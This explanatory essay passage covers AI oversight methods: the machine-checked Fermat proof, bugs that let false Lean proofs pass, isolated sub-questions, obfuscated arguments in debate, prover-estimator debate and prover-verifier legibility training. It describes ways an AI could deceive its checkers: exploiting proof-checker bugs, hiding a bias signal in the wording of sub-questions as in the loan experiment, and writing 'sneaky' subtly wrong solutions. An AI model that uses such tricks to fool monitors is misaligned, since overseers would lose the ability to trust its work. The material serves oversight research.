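The last row is the same for every method because each one covers only cases in which the steps exist. To learn what a system does without the steps, an overseer has to run it without them. This also applies to fast models distilled from a slow process.

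### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

A formal proof checker gives the strongest assurance in the table, but that assurance covers little. In the proof checker Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules of logic.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do next. The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

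Nobody could have become confident in a proof of that size by reading it. If each theorem independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains why checking each theorem separately was not enough. The agents' platform compiled each proof on its own and assumed that the theorems used in that proof were true. If two theorems had relied on each other, the platform could have marked both as proved when neither was. The team therefore recompiled everything as a single project. That build would have failed if any step were unproved or if the theorem rested on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool then confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted every part of the proof.

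Lean's check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so it would accept the same files from a mathematician or from a program that produced them by chance. Anthropic published excerpts from Claude's reasoning during the run but did not verify the mathematics in them, and some of it is wrong. On the last evening, another agent objected to a lemma (a minor supporting theorem) that Claude had approved. Claude rechecked its argument and found that it had canceled a multiplication where the rules didn't permit it, so the lemma was false as written. Someone who relied on Claude's approval would have been misled, but the mistake couldn't have made the final theorem false, because a false lemma has no valid proof for Lean to accept.

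The proof also provides no evidence about what Claude would have done if it had failed to find one. A system that would have reported failure and a system that would have tried to fool the checker could both produce the same correct files.

### What the checker takes on trust

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to understand because the statement takes one line. The intermediate theorems need more care because several carry the names of famous results but cover only the special cases this proof needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general versions.

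Outside mathematics, most of the difficulty can be in defining what the statement means. To get a formal proof that a claim should be paid, the insurer would first need exact definitions of a burst pipe and an empty house. Disputes over claims are usually about such definitions, and a proof checker cannot verify that the insurer chose fair ones.

The checker can also have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Trail of Bits (2026), a security company, presents a very short "proof" that received Lean's usual check marks. It exploited a mismatch in how Lean extracts part of a string of text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole string. Together, these results implied that an empty string was not empty, and anyone can prove anything from a contradiction. A command that lists a proof's assumptions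 exposed the trick, because the list included an extra axiom that the compiler is correct.

A bug in the kernel was more serious. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of numbers, with no visible gaps. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited the way the kernel handled certain nested definitions. The developers released a fix within days. Nanoda didn't share the bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore help a great deal against honest mistakes, but somewhat less against an author trying to fool both checkers. In its recommendations for checks, the Lean guide groups unreviewed AI-generated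 proofs with malicious ones.

### What a separate context keeps out

Isolated sub-questions come with a guarantee that also holds by construction. In symbols, the answer to sub-question i is

aᵢ = F(qᵢ, c, θ, r)

Here qᵢ is the text of the sub-question, c is the standing instructions and examples, θ is the model's parameters, or weights, and r is the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. These are the only inputs if the call has no access to search or other tools. If the insurer changes the claimant's ZIP code but the sub-question about the plumber's report stays the same, so does the probability of each possible answer. This is true however biased the model is, and we can know it without running an experiment or interpreting the network.

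The guarantee covers each sub-answer once the sub-question is fixed, but not the call that writes the sub-questions, which receives the whole claim. That call might produce a question about whether the report confirms a burst pipe for one claimant, and about whether it rules out poor maintenance for another. Both are reasonable questions, but the second is much harder to answer in the claimant's favor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues therefore expected isolation to reduce bias only if the sub-questions did not contain the cause of the bias.

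Wording can also carry a message. If the model can phrase each of ten sub-questions in two equally natural ways, it can write the list in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, all of which can look normal. In the loan experiment, a single distinction in the rewritten application's tone was enough to signal to the next step whether to approve the loan. The insurer can test for this by changing only the ZIP code, running the splitting step many times, and comparing the sub-questions.

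The weights, θ, are the same in every call, so the workers can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions. If its errors were independent, three separate calls would all be wrong about one time in a million. If every error came from false information stored in the weights, all three would be wrong one time in a hundred, and their agreement would add no evidence beyond a single answer.

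### A hundred steps at 99%

Good steps don't add up to a good argument unless they are very good. If an argument has 100 steps, each is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To raise this to 90%, the error rate would have to fall from one step in 100 to about one in 950. If errors tend to occur together, a flawless argument is more likely, because the same number of mistakes are concentrated in fewer arguments.

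An overseer can do almost as well by checking every step. If she catches nine out of ten bad steps and has them corrected, the error rate falls to one in 1,000, and the chance of a flawless argument rises to about 90%.

Spot checks do much worse. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and the overseer picks ten at random and judges them perfectly, she finds the flaw 10% of the time. She would need to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. But if ten steps are wrong, a random check of ten finds at least one about 67% of the time.

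Spot checks are therefore useful for arguments that would still hold despite a few mistakes. A conclusion based on many separate pieces of evidence may hold unless a large share of them are wrong, and a sample would probably reveal errors that common. But when an argument depends on every step, it can fail because of a single error that the sample misses.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Researchers had hoped to avoid checking every step by having a second AI system point out the bad one. In debate, two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into parts, the other picks a part to attack, and they repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

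In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a serious problem with checking every step. They had people debate physics questions before judges who reasoned carefully but knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which one step was false and neither debater could tell which. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show the judge where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

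A standard example relies on fast tests that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to argue that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. The debater claims that there is no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89. The second claim is false, since 8,051 is 83 × 97, and this is easy to find out for such a small number. If the number were the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, both debaters could run the fast test and know that a factor existed, but neither could say which half of the range contained it.

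The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge. The dishonest one then splits that half in two, and the honest debater guesses again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible ranges, and the honest debater has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the one that contains the factor.

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks some statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

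A

If A, then F

Exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. The debater can keep splitting each claim in a similar way, and only one of the resulting claims will be false, however many there are.

A judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Trees of sub-questions have the same weakness if a split produces questions the model can't answer reliably. The tree may then return a wrong answer, and people can't always tell it from a good tree without inspecting all of it.

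Their work also bears on whether an expert's steps show how the expert reached a conclusion. The expert may have relied on intuition built up over many problems, which a lay judge can't check. To convince the judge, even an honest expert may have to construct a different argument. A judge who checked every step of that argument would have good reason to accept the conclusion but would still know little about how the expert reached it.

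### Making the author find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what each side has to do. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

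In the example with the large number, Bob can say that he is certain one of the two claims is false and that each has an even chance of being the false one. In simplified form, Alice's reward for a subclaim is

s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, s is 1 if Alice calls it too low and −1 if she calls it too high, and v is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if false. Alice gains or loses 0.5, and because she doesn't know where the factor is, she averages zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her. In later rounds, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with what his next estimates imply, and in the last round with a human judgment. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover what she lost earlier.

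Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if she can answer all her own subclaims correctly and her argument is stable. They also prove that, against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep her average reward low without using much more computation than she does.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion must change with probability at most

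ρ × ε

An argument with a small ρ is stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies found that a drug works, and ten of those 40, chosen at random, are overturned. Each favorable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion always fails because the majority is gone, so ρ is 4. Suppose instead that an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and one step, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

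Bob can defeat the longer argument, even if the argument is correct, by doubting every step slightly. The protocol then rejects a true conclusion, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer error. They suggest that future systems might use a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims, because mathematical proofs are often delicate in this way, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

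Their guarantee for Bob contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the splits must be small. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him from the true answers, which nobody would have for the hard questions that debate is meant for, so in practice training would have to find him.

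The original version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition. The result still concerns average rewards over many questions, and doesn't guarantee that the judge will be right about any particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what to do about systematic human errors and about debaters who hide information in their choice of subclaims, as the model did in the loan experiment.

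Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that repeatedly split questions. That seems right, since the theorem protects against false conclusions by excluding unstable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

Geoffrey Irving divides the safety of such methods into two questions. The first is whether the full, slow computation would be safe, including in slightly altered forms. The second is whether training for debate produces a system that behaves like one of those forms. A correct protocol helps mainly with the second question. If the people who judge the final claims are consistently biased, the slow computation will be wrong, and so will a system that matches it perfectly.

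Even a full solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments would leave some behavior uncovered. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists what else a developer would need, including good human input and guarantees that training explores enough possible behavior. The sketch argues that with all of these in place, and with training that continues during use, debate could be enough in low-stakes settings, where no single action can do great harm. The argument doesn't cover a system that could do irreversible damage the first time its behavior changed.

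### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed why this might be necessary. The researchers trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math and rewarded it only for correct answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

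Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the prover's latest attempts to fool the previous one.

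The verifiers became harder to fool, and the mistakes in the sneaky solutions changed from obvious blunders to single subtle errors, such as a slip in turning words into an equation. People also got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a checker. This suggests that developers can make text easier for people to check without asking people to rate it. But the method needs problems with known answers, and the tests used easy ones.

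When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, using copies of one model to check each other's steps may create a worse problem than shared mistakes, because a model trying to mislead its checker could more easily predict which false steps the checker would accept.

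Training the prover to write checkable solutions also made it less accurate. It got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, largely removed the tax by splitting the job between two models. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier could check, and penalized it for changing the answer. The solver alone was right 57.0% of the time, and the solver and translator together were right 56.9% of the time. A single model, trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had trained theirs, was right 22.3% of the time.

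The models were small and old, and the researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also point out that the single model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which may partly explain its low score.

Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether someone can verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reached it. Kim and Lee's design makes that separation explicit, because the solver finishes before the translator begins, so the translator's checkable steps can't have produced the answer. This doesn't matter to a teacher who wants a correct solution to hand out, but an overseer who wants to know why the solver chose its answer would have to go back to the solver's own text, which is subject to the same doubts as any chain of thought.
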